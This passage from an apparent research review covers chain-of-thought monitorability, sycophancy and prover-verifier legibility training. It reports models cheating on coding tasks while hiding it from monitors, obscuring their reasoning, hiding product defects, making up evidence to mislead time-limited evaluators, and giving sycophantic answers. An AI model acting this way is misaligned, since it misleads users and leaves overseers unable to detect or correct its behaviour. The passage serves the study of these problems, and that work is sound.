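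Plausible and faithful explanations differ when people would not accept the real reason for a decision. Siegel and colleagues cite an experiment in which eight leading models made decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. Changing details of the applications showed that gender, race, religion, fluency in Spanish and the formality of an applicant's writing affected the decisions, but the models' explanations did not mention these factors. Preference tuning does not encourage models to mention them, since raters would probably prefer an explanation that cited the applicant's qualifications. Neither of the two studies compared base and tuned models on decisions of this kind.

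## Whether written reasoning can be relied on for oversight

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can influence that answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. Developers therefore use other language models, called monitors, to read this reasoning, or chain of thought, and flag signs of cheating or deception. How far developers can rely on this monitoring depends on two properties of the reasoning. The first is whether the answer depends on it, meaning that deleting or altering the reasoning would change the answer. The second is whether it discloses the influences a reader needs to know about, such as a hint the model is following or an intention to mislead the user.

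Suppose a user describes a quarrel between two flatmates, Ann and Beth, and asks who behaved badly, adding that it was probably Beth. The model lists Beth's faults and blames her. It would have blamed Ann without writing the list, so its answer depends on the written reasoning. But the list never mentions the user's hint, which led the model to look for Beth's faults. Suppose instead that the model writes that the user seems to want Beth blamed and that it will go along. This discloses the hint, even if the model would have blamed Beth without writing anything.

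A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning needs that reasoning to disclose what the monitor is checking for. Disclosure is more likely when the model can't reach its answer without writing out the steps, because it then has less freedom over what to write. Scott Emmons and colleagues found in 2025 that models have more difficulty evading monitors when a task requires them to compute in the chain of thought.

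### Tests of dependence and disclosure

*Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early tests, which date from 2023. Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer. They compared answers with and without a biased cue in the prompt, and found that cues could change the answer without being mentioned in the reasoning. Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on the reasoning. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes, paraphrased it or replaced it with filler, then measured how the answer changed.

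Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024), in *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, illustrate the cutting test with the question "5! equals what?" If the model fails to answer 120 after seeing only "5! = 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5" but succeeds once it has the remaining steps, those steps probably contributed. They tried to raise scores on this test by fine-tuning models on their highest-scoring reasoning, putting such reasoning in the prompt, and editing internal activations. The gains were small and did not carry over well from one dataset to another.

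In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues ran the hint test on reasoning models and again found that the chain of thought sometimes omitted hints that had influenced the answer. James Chua and Owain Evans looked only at cases where adding a cue had changed the answer. The reasoning models they tested acknowledged the cue more often than non-reasoning models, but not always, and the rate varied with the type of cue.

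In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a long chain of thought affects a model's answer. They stopped the model after every eighth sentence of its reasoning and had it continue from there many times. They called an eight-sentence stretch consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it had changed the probability of the model's final answer by more than 10 percentage points. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, 42% of the chains written by OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B contained a consequential stretch. When the smaller GPT-OSS-20B judged everyday ethical disputes, only 15% of its chains contained one.

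These figures probably understate how much the answers depend on the written reasoning. With 50 continuations per stopping point, an answer near 50–50 would have to shift by roughly 25 points to count, so the test misses reasoning that changes the answer gradually. Still, many of these answers seem to have been more or less settled before the model began to write. When the researchers added a cue towards option B, the share of B answers rose from 18% to 29%, and the share of chains with a consequential stretch rose from 15% to 24%. The sample was only 100 disputes and the error ranges overlap, but the change is in the same direction as in the Beth example. Reasoning can affect the answer more when something outside it is steering the model, so a high dependence score does not guarantee that the reasoning discloses that influence.

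There is little evidence on which stages of training strengthen or weaken the link. Zidi Xiong and colleagues reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards can improve monitorability even when that isn't the goal of training, though the effect depends strongly on the mix of training data. By contrast, *Truthful or Fabricated?* reported that preference tuning against a reward model made models more likely to use planted solutions without saying so. Ley and colleagues found that instruction tuning on selected reasoning hardly helped. Because these findings come from different tests, they can't establish how much each stage contributes. That would require measuring the link at successive training checkpoints, as Karouzos and colleagues did for diversity.

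Training with checkable rewards can also lead a model to give an answer that contradicts its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues cite an example from Anthropic's training of Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model repeatedly calculated 24, noticed that it kept writing 48, and finally gave 48, which earned the reward. Anthropic often saw this where the training data contained a wrong answer, and rarely in ordinary pilot use. In another case, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that 27,903 + 32,768 = 237. The sum is 60,671, but 237 was the benchmark's correct answer, and Anthropic suspects that the model had memorised it.

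### Why rewarding the reasoning can hide it

Developers might hope to get cleaner reasoning by penalising a model whenever its chain of thought mentions cheating. The reweighting formula for preference tuning shows how this can go wrong. In an invented coding task, cheating passes the tests more reliably than honest work. An honest attempt earns a reward of 1 and a cheating one earns 2, but a monitor subtracts 2 if the reasoning admits to the cheating. With β = 0.25, the optimal model behaves as follows.

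| Attempt | Starting probability | Optimum without monitor | Optimum with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 70% | 4% | 56% |
| Cheats and admits it | 29% | 93% | 0.4% |
| Cheats silently | 1% | 3% | 44% |

The penalty reduces the rate of cheating from 96% to 44%. But the share of cheating disclosed in the reasoning falls from 97% to 1%, so a developer watching the monitor would conclude that the cheating had almost stopped.

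In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed that monitors detected cheating by coding agents better with access to the chain of thought than from actions and outputs alone. When they penalised an agent based on a monitor's judgments, it could keep cheating while its reasoning became less informative. Anwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct under similar pressure and kept the run that cheated most. On held-out programming tasks, that model cheated in 86% of attempts, and a monitor reading its reasoning caught 1.4% of those cheating attempts.

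Training can also affect the reasoning indirectly. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B to give shorter responses, which cut its median reasoning on GPQA Diamond from 881 tokens to 261. Another model's rating of how complete and readable the reasoning was fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on a scale from 0 to 4. Nathaniel Mitrani Hadida and colleagues found in 2026 that supervising only a model's outputs can teach it to obscure its reasoning, and that the effect can spread to new tasks. This is probably because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answers, so a model that learns to avoid a subject in its answers may avoid it in its reasoning too.

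Even training on documents about monitoring can lead a model to obscure its reasoning. In an experiment that Reilly Haskins, Bilal Chughtai and Joshua Engels reported in March 2026, documents taught a customer-support model to conceal product defects and then described a monitor that checked for such concealment. The model learned to obscure its reasoning although the documents contained no examples of this.

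Hiding the chain of thought from the models that grade training runs is a sensible but incomplete precaution. If a grader rewards reasoning that looks well behaved, the model can earn the reward by leaving out incriminating thoughts. The developer then loses evidence of misbehavior, and the model is no more honest. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines an OpenAI report on cases where graders accidentally scored recent models' reasoning. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not damaged monitorability, and the outside reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis.

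OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A record of what each grader could read would be an obvious thing to include.

### How researchers measure monitorability

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability to include what monitors can detect from a model's actions as well as from its reasoning. In 2025, Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed three ways to test it. An intervention test changes the input, such as by adding a hint, and measures whether a monitor can tell that the change influenced the model. A process test measures whether the monitor can find a valid route to a correct answer in the reasoning. An outcome-property test measures whether the monitor can detect behaviour that researchers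 can label independently, such as cheating on a coding task that has no honest solution.

It is hard to tell from intervention tests how many hint-dependent answers a monitor catches, because a model may give the hinted answer even without the hint. Suppose a model gives that answer in 85 of 100 runs with the hint and 25 of 100 without it. At least 60 of the 85 answers then depended on the hint. If exactly 60 did, and the monitor detects the hint's influence in 51 of the 85, it caught between 26 (43%) and 51 (85%) of the 60. The lower figure applies if 25 of the detections were for answers the model would have given anyway.

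In general, let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the rates of the hinted answer with and without the hint, and let $t$ be the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags when the hint is present. With $R = (p_1 - p_0)/p_1$, the share $c$ of hint-caused answers that it catches lies between two bounds:

$$\max\left\{0, \frac{t + R - 1}{R}\right\} \;\le\; c \;\le\; \min\left\{1, \frac{t}{R}\right\}$$

The 2025 measure corresponds to the upper bound, so it can make a model look better than it is. Fu and colleagues added a lower bound, and Guan and two colleagues published equivalent bounds in October 2026. A monitor that flagged every run would get a perfect score on both bounds, so Fu and colleagues multiply each bound by the share of runs without the hinted answer that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged.

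### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better able to control what it writes there. It sometimes avoided detection in tests that pushed it to do so. OpenAI saw no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and takes this to mean that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Emmons and colleagues' result would lead us to expect the risk in those tasks.

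The overview stresses that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade. But monitorability also fell on OpenAI's standard evaluations, according to the model's system card (the technical document released with it), as quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*. OpenAI ran its tests both with and without an incentive to evade. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the card calls the decrease "substantial".

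A model that can shape its chain of thought at will can also keep things out of it. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated models' lack of such control as reassuring, but Astra weakens that reassurance.

OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol and received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This is compatible with Astra's lower disclosure, since a model can misbehave less often and disclose less when it does. However, if the flags came from a monitor that reads the chain of thought, some of the drop in flags could be due to the lower disclosure.

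The decline should not be attributed to a particular training stage. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes Astra as a looped Transformer, a design that passes information through the same layers several times and so can do more computation between written tokens. The safety researchers in the article feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could not follow models' reasoning at all, but they did not claim that it had necessarily made Astra harder to monitor.

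OpenAI still calls preserving monitorability a core goal, but says that auditing also needs methods that look beyond the chain of thought. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI has also invited scrutiny from Apollo Research, an outside AI safety organisation, whose assessment will include whether reasoning behind any attempt to subvert OpenAI's safeguards would be detectable.

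### Training answers to depend on the reasoning

Two groups have tried to reverse such declines by training. Anwar and colleagues reward reasoning for being informative about the output. For each prompt $x$, the model writes $n$ chains of thought $z_1, \dots, z_n$, each followed by an output $o_i$. The reward for a chain compares how probable its output is after that chain with how probable the same output is, on average, after all of them:

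$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log \pi(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \pi(o_i \mid x, z_k)\right]$$

Suppose the model writes four chains, and one of them ends in a one-token answer. If that answer has probability 0.9 after its own chain and 0.1 after each of the others, the average is 0.3 and the reward is $\log(0.9/0.3) = \log 3$, or about 1.1. If it has probability 0.9 after every chain, the reward is zero, because the answer is equally likely whichever chain the model writes. The average reward estimates the mutual information between reasoning and output, which is how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output, given the prompt. Training concentrates on the less informative chains. It doesn't involve a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade.

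This rewards a model when its output depends on its reasoning, even if the reasoning doesn't disclose what the model will do. A model that always wrote that it would cheat when it was about to work honestly, and the reverse, could still get full reward. Anwar and colleagues therefore penalise the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain of thought. The model can still choose different reasoning, but it loses reward if it gives familiar words a private meaning.

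On the Qwen model that cheated in 86% of attempts, the method cut cheating to 27% and raised the share of tasks solved properly from 11% to 49%. The monitor caught 37% of the remaining cheats, up from 1.4%, and wrongly flagged only 4% of other attempts. Without the penalty, the monitor caught 55% of cheats but wrongly flagged 20% of other attempts, and the model solved only 21% of the tasks.

The researchers also had the original, cheating model write code from the retrained model's reasoning. It solved 48% of the tasks this way, compared with 12% using its own reasoning. So retraining helped mainly by changing the reasoning the model wrote, and the original model could already follow that new reasoning. Most of the apparent gain in openness was a change in behaviour, though the remaining cheating had also become easier to detect.

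The customer-support model had denied known defects in 56% of relevant conversations. Training reduced this to 25%, and the monitor's success rate at catching denials rose from 40% to 93%. For the model with shortened reasoning, the method recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on GPQA Diamond while keeping 80% of the saving in length. On AIME, a set of competition maths problems, it recovered only 24% of the lost monitorability.

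Results on undamaged models are more relevant to ordinary tuning, and they are modest. GPT-OSS-120B's rating on GPQA Diamond rose from 3.79 to 3.84, but its median reasoning also grew by 44%, which leaves more room for the information a judge looks for. On three safety benchmarks, the method raised monitors' scores for predicting whether DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B would respond safely by 3 to 11 points, to between 66% and 75%. Guessing would score 50%.

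Accuracy fell slightly or not at all, as these percentages for GPT-OSS-120B show. In each "retrained" row, the researchers used the looser of two limits on how far outputs could change.

| Version | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.4 | 78.6 | 77.9 |
| Original, retrained | 49.6 | 79.0 | 80.8 |
| Shortened reasoning | 44.3 | 75.5 | 58.8 |
| Shortened reasoning, retrained | 46.6 | 76.7 | 64.2 |

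### Training reasoning to disclose influences

Fu and colleagues train for disclosure. They built 3,810 pairs of prompts that differ only in an added piece of evidence, a suggested answer, or pressure to answer wrongly or deceive. Then they trained Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Mistral Small 3.2-24B in three separate ways:

- In supervised fine-tuning, a copy of the model received private guidance to explain what part the addition had played. The model then learned to imitate these responses without seeing the guidance.
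- In reinforcement learning, another model judged the answer and the reasoning separately. The reward was 4 if the answer matched the addition's target and the reasoning cited the addition as a reason, −2 if only one of these held, and 0 if neither did.
- In on-policy self-distillation, the model wrote its own responses, and a frozen copy with the private guidance supplied better probabilities for each token of the reasoning.

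They evaluated the results with three monitors on 12 tasks from a separate benchmark. The score based on the upper bound rose in all 27 combinations of model, method and monitor, and the one based on the lower bound rose in 26. These are the lower-bound scores, out of 100, with GPT-OSS-120B as the monitor:

| Model | Before | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
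| Qwen3.5-4B | 69 | 78 | 83 | 73 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68 | 72 | 68 | 70 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 37 | 51 | 62 | 46 |

The gains depend on the monitor. Reinforcement learning raised Mistral's score by 25 points with this monitor but by only 6 with Llama 3.3 70B as the monitor. The main results measure monitorability and don't show whether the training reduced task accuracy.

One test prompt casts the model as a product manager for a VPN app that is marketed as private but collects user data. The prompt adds that downloads, and the manager's promotion, may suffer unless the app's description highlights privacy. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B wrote that it must refuse to deceive people for the sake of downloads, then advertised the app as private anyway. After each kind of training, it still advertised the app as private, but its reasoning cited the pressure. Each of the three monitors then detected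 the pressure's influence in all four of its judgments, whereas before training they had detected it in one of twelve judgments in total.

When a prompt asks for a wrong or deceptive answer, the reinforcement learning reward is 4 for a response that complies and explains why, and 0 for one that simply answers honestly. This could teach a model to misbehave openly, which helps a monitor but isn't what most developers want.

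It could also teach a model to credit suggestions it did not use. The suggested answers in the training data were all correct, so a model that solved the problem unaided would still earn the full reward by crediting the suggestion. The evaluation would not detect this. A model that cites the hint every time it gives the hinted answer, and never otherwise, gets a perfect score because both bounds equal 1, even if it would often have given that answer without the hint. The private guidance in the other two methods is safer in this respect because it lets the model say that it rejected the addition or agreed with it independently.

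Fu and colleagues acknowledge that higher scores don't prove that the reasoning is more faithful, and they did not test their models under instructions to conceal. Researchers could check directly for false confessions by giving a trained model hints towards answers it already gives reliably and counting how often it claims to have needed them.

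## Answers that convince and answers that can be checked

Someone who only wants to know whether an answer is right may not care how the model reached it. Suppose a model claims that 8,051 isn't prime because it equals 83 × 97. Anyone can confirm this by multiplying, but the proof doesn't show whether the model tried one prime after another, noticed that 8,051 is 90² − 7², or had memorised the factors. The answer is legible, because a less capable reader can easily check it, but it isn't a faithful account of how the model found the factors.

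Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, split legibility into two conditions. Completeness requires the model to give correct solutions that the checker accepts. Soundness requires the checker to reject every incorrect solution, including those that a model of the same kind wrote to fool it. Neither people nor neural networks can meet these conditions perfectly, so researchers measure how often a checker accepts correct solutions and how often it accepts incorrect ones. A convincing answer is not legible if the checker would have accepted a similar wrong answer just as readily.

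### How approval can reward persuasion

Raters sometimes approve wrong answers. A reward model learns from their choices, including these mistakes, and optimisation then favours the kinds of wrong answers that raters approve. In the following invented example, raters can spot a clumsy error but not a convincing one, so they give a convincing wrong answer the same reward as a correct one. The last column applies the reweighting formula for preference tuning.

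| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 1 | 82% |
| Wrong and clumsy | 45% | 0 | 10% |
| Wrong but convincing | 5% | 1 | 8% |

Tuning raises accuracy from 50% to 82%, so users see fewer errors. But the share of wrong answers that are convincing rises from 10% to 45%, so users have more trouble recognising the remaining errors. The convincing wrong answer would make up 20% of all answers if raters gave it half a point more than the correct one, perhaps because it sounded more certain.

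### An experiment with time-limited evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of whether ordinary RLHF has this effect on real people. The study used two tasks with known right answers. In the question-answering task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem.

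They instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter models for each task, then trained them further with PPO. For question answering, they tried a general reward model, trained on user preferences from the website Chatbot Arena, and a task-specific one, trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments. For programming, they had too few human evaluations to train a reward model. A pilot study had shown that evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

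They then hired evaluators, without telling them which model had produced each output. For question answering, 35 experienced readers had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. For programming, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The table shows the results before and after RLHF. The last column shows how often evaluators accepted a wrong output, counting only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

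| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more outputs, although correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, they were wrong more than half the time. They used the full three minutes on questions for both models and spent slightly longer on programs from the tuned model, so they weren't being careless.

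Both the original and tuned versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the tuned version did it more convincingly. It once defended a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The tuned programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, which forced evaluators to rely on tests. One of its programs passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program for the same problem was also wrong, passing 58.3%, but it was tidy enough for the evaluator to find the mistake.

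As a control, Wen and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning with true correctness as the reward. On a random subset of 160 questions, correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less than under the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. But rewarding correctness didn't necessarily make answers legible. On question answering, the reward didn't depend on the argument, so the arguments were generally unconvincing and led evaluators to choose "not sure". Such answers are more often correct, but they fail on completeness because readers don't accept them.

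### Objections to the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found serious problems with the question-answering task. The training program cut the prompt to a few hundred tokens, and GPT-4o judged that about 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models received none of the story. The model therefore usually couldn't learn the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have identified it. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

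They then switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, gave the full story to both the model and the general reward model, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. With the new model but the old, shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result seems to depend on both the choice of model and the missing text.

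*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that popular training software often truncates text, and that they withheld the story from the task-specific reward model on purpose because real raters don't have time to check long references. Simulating that constraint is reasonable, but their paper had presented the set-up as standard practice without mentioning either limitation.

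The programming result is probably more reliable, although the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would still be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They also accept the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' feedback.

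The replication doesn't change the finding that evaluators accepted more wrong outputs. But the question-answering figures mostly describe a model that had little chance of answering correctly and could only learn to sound right, so they are a poor guide to the size of the effect in a well-run training pipeline. A smaller effect is not ruled out, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study. Nobody has checked whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong had become more convincing, and the invented example above shows that convincing errors can rise along with accuracy.

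### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is often explained by the same mechanism, applied to the user's opinions instead of the quality of an argument. Even a slight preference for agreement could produce it, because tuning can amplify a small majority. If raters choose the agreeing reply in 55% of comparisons, a model that initially agrees half the time would agree 88% of the time at the optimum for β = 0.1. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a correction to training that prevents agreement with users' stances from increasing while keeping the model as close as possible to the ordinary tuned model.

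If this were the main cause, sycophancy should appear mostly at the preference stage. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this on three models with published checkpoints. They used three benchmarks:

- SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a maths or medical question when the user argues against it, with up to four rebuttals that become more elaborate.
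- The Perez benchmark measures how often a model takes the user's side on philosophy, politics or language research, given two options and a description of the user's views.
- ELEPHANT measures how often a model flatters people who ask for advice, for example by validating their feelings or accepting a doubtful premise.

The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses after each stage. Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 underwent reinforcement learning with checkable rewards between the measurements in the last two columns.

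| Benchmark and model | Base | Instruction tuning | Preference tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval, SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval, Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval, Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez, SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez, Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez, Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
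| ELEPHANT, SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT, Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT, Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference tuning increased sycophancy in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Instruction tuning had much larger effects. It made all three models more likely to flatter people and agree with their opinions, but less likely to abandon a correct answer. The largest increase late in training was nearly 12 points, for Olmo 3 on opinions. It came during reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, which shouldn't depend on anyone's approval.

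Other evidence suggests a bigger role for the preference stage. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO and stayed high afterwards. This may not contradict the small changes in the table, because the two papers measure sycophancy differently and a low rate can double by gaining a few points. Even with neutral data, DPO made models more sycophantic when the model that wrote the preferred answers was more sycophantic than the one that wrote the rejected answers. A developer could therefore add sycophancy at this stage without the usual cause, raters rewarding flattery.

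Some of the disagreement comes from treating sycophancy as a single behaviour. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages on multiple-choice questions, and measured separately how firmly a model held its answer and how strongly a suggestion moved it. Firmness is the log-probability of the model's own answer minus that of the suggested one, and the "push" is how much the suggestion reduces this difference.

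Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 and a particular wrong answer 0.1. Measured as the log of their ratio, the right answer's lead is $\log 8$, or 2.08. The user writes "I think the answer is B", naming the wrong answer, and the probabilities move to 0.5 and 0.4. The lead falls by 1.86 to 0.22, but the model still answers correctly. If a second model started with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, its lead would be only 0.51, and the same reduction would make it switch to the wrong answer. If researchers count only changed answers, the second model looks more sycophantic, even though the suggestion moved both models equally.

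With this correction, Yao and colleagues found two behaviours with different origins. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. This makes sense for a model that predicts text, since a professor's answer on the web is more likely to be right. Post-training changed the size of these effects and made models firmer.

When the user responded to an answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right.", base models largely kept their answers. Every post-trained checkpoint, including those that had only been through instruction tuning, dropped correct answers more often than its base model did. When the objection named an alternative, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers about as readily as loosely held ones. They seem to have been complying with the user, because a model that treated the objection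 as evidence should change its loosely held answers more often.

Yang and colleagues' base models, by contrast, abandoned correct answers more often than the tuned ones did. This is probably because SycEval's rebuttals include arguments and citations, which base models already defer to, and because base models hold their answers less firmly. These results suggest that the deference comes from pre-training, that instruction tuning adds much of the flattery and compliance, and that preference tuning adds more in some recipes. The open models are an incomplete guide to commercial assistants. Tülu 3's preference data and part of Olmo 3's came from judgments by GPT models, and the usual explanation may fit better where a developer trains on ratings from the model's own users.

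### Training with a checker and a deceiver

Rewarding only correct answers avoids the problem of mistaken approval, but it can make solutions hard to check. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model from the GPT-4 family with reinforcement learning on grade-school maths problems, with a reward that depended only on the final answer. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways within one response, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge a solution became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on.

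The researchers' remedy was to have the model, called the prover, write solutions for a much smaller model, the verifier. The training has several rounds, each with the following steps:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover practises two roles, set by its prompt. In the helpful role, it earns reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for solutions that are incorrect and convince the verifier.
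3. The new solutions, including the successful deceptions, go into the verifier's training data for the next round. Both models then start again from their original weights.

In the version that worked best, the prover's reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for that problem and role. Suppose the verifier scores a correct solution 1.5 points above average. The prover gets 1.5 if it wrote the solution in the helpful role and −1.5 if it wrote it in the sneaky role. For an incorrect solution, the signs are reversed. Any solution that scores below average gets −1 in either role, so a solution has to be convincing before its correctness affects the reward.

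The sneaky role gives the verifier many convincing mistakes labelled as wrong, which ordinary preference data often lack. In one late example, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. Each gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The solution is orderly and explains every step, but it gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore rounds up to four gallons instead of three, and each person pays $100 instead of $75.

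Over successive rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. The training also helped human checkers, although no human had taken part in it. In the main study, 75 contractors made nearly 16,000 judgments, and they assessed the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly in later rounds. By the end, its solutions were as legible as the original model's and correct substantially more often. The evidence that people became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors is weaker. It comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected their judgments.

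The method worked when the verifier's pre-training compute was roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. When the verifier was as large as the prover, solutions were accurate but hard to read, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar model.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for the verifier's score, which is closer to ordinary RLHF with a reward model that the developer keeps updating. The verifier improved somewhat, but people did not become significantly better at judging the solutions. This comparison also comes from the flawed pilot. Correctness labels therefore seem important, which limits the method to subjects where someone already knows many of the answers. It would be hard to apply to advice or political questions, where sycophancy is most likely.

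### The legibility tax and a possible way around it

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the two accuracies at about 60% and 80%.

The tax may arise because the prover works out the answer in the same text that it presents to the verifier, so it can't use steps that help it but confuse the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model reason freely and training another to turn its work into a readable proof. They also warned that pressure on the reasoning itself could teach a model to hide its intentions, as happens when developers penalise incriminating chains of thought.

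Kim and Lee put this suggestion into practice. They first trained a solver, based on Llama 2 7B Chat, only to get correct answers. Then they froze it and trained a translator from the same starting model to rewrite its solutions for a smaller verifier, Qwen2 1.5B. In one role, the translator has to keep the solver's final answer and make the solution convincing. In the other, it sees the correct answer and has to write a convincing argument for a wrong one. These are the accuracies on 1,024 maths problems:

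| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier training | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's final answer 99.8% of the time, so the tax almost disappeared, whereas the ordinary method's tax was nearly 35 points. But a translator that simply copied the solver's text would also have kept its accuracy. The method is useful only if the translations are easier to check, and there is little evidence that they are. Kim and Lee observed that the translations became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, but they ran no tests with people. They also note that the ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may account for some of its low score. The experiment covered a single dataset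 and fairly weak models.

The solver was wrong on 43% of the problems, and the translator has to present those answers too. During training, it loses reward if its version of a wrong answer is especially convincing, but it loses even more if the version scores below average. It therefore does best with a version that scores just above average, which doesn't clearly warn the reader. A good verifier might still catch the error, but the main thing left to test is whether a person would.

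## Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

If a model's confidence is a good guide, readers can use it to decide how far to trust an answer they can't check. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Calibration is different from accuracy, since a model that gets half its answers wrong is still perfectly calibrated if its confidence is always 50%.

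The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort $N$ answers into bins by confidence, typically ten bins, and compare the average confidence in each bin $B_m$ with the share of right answers. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

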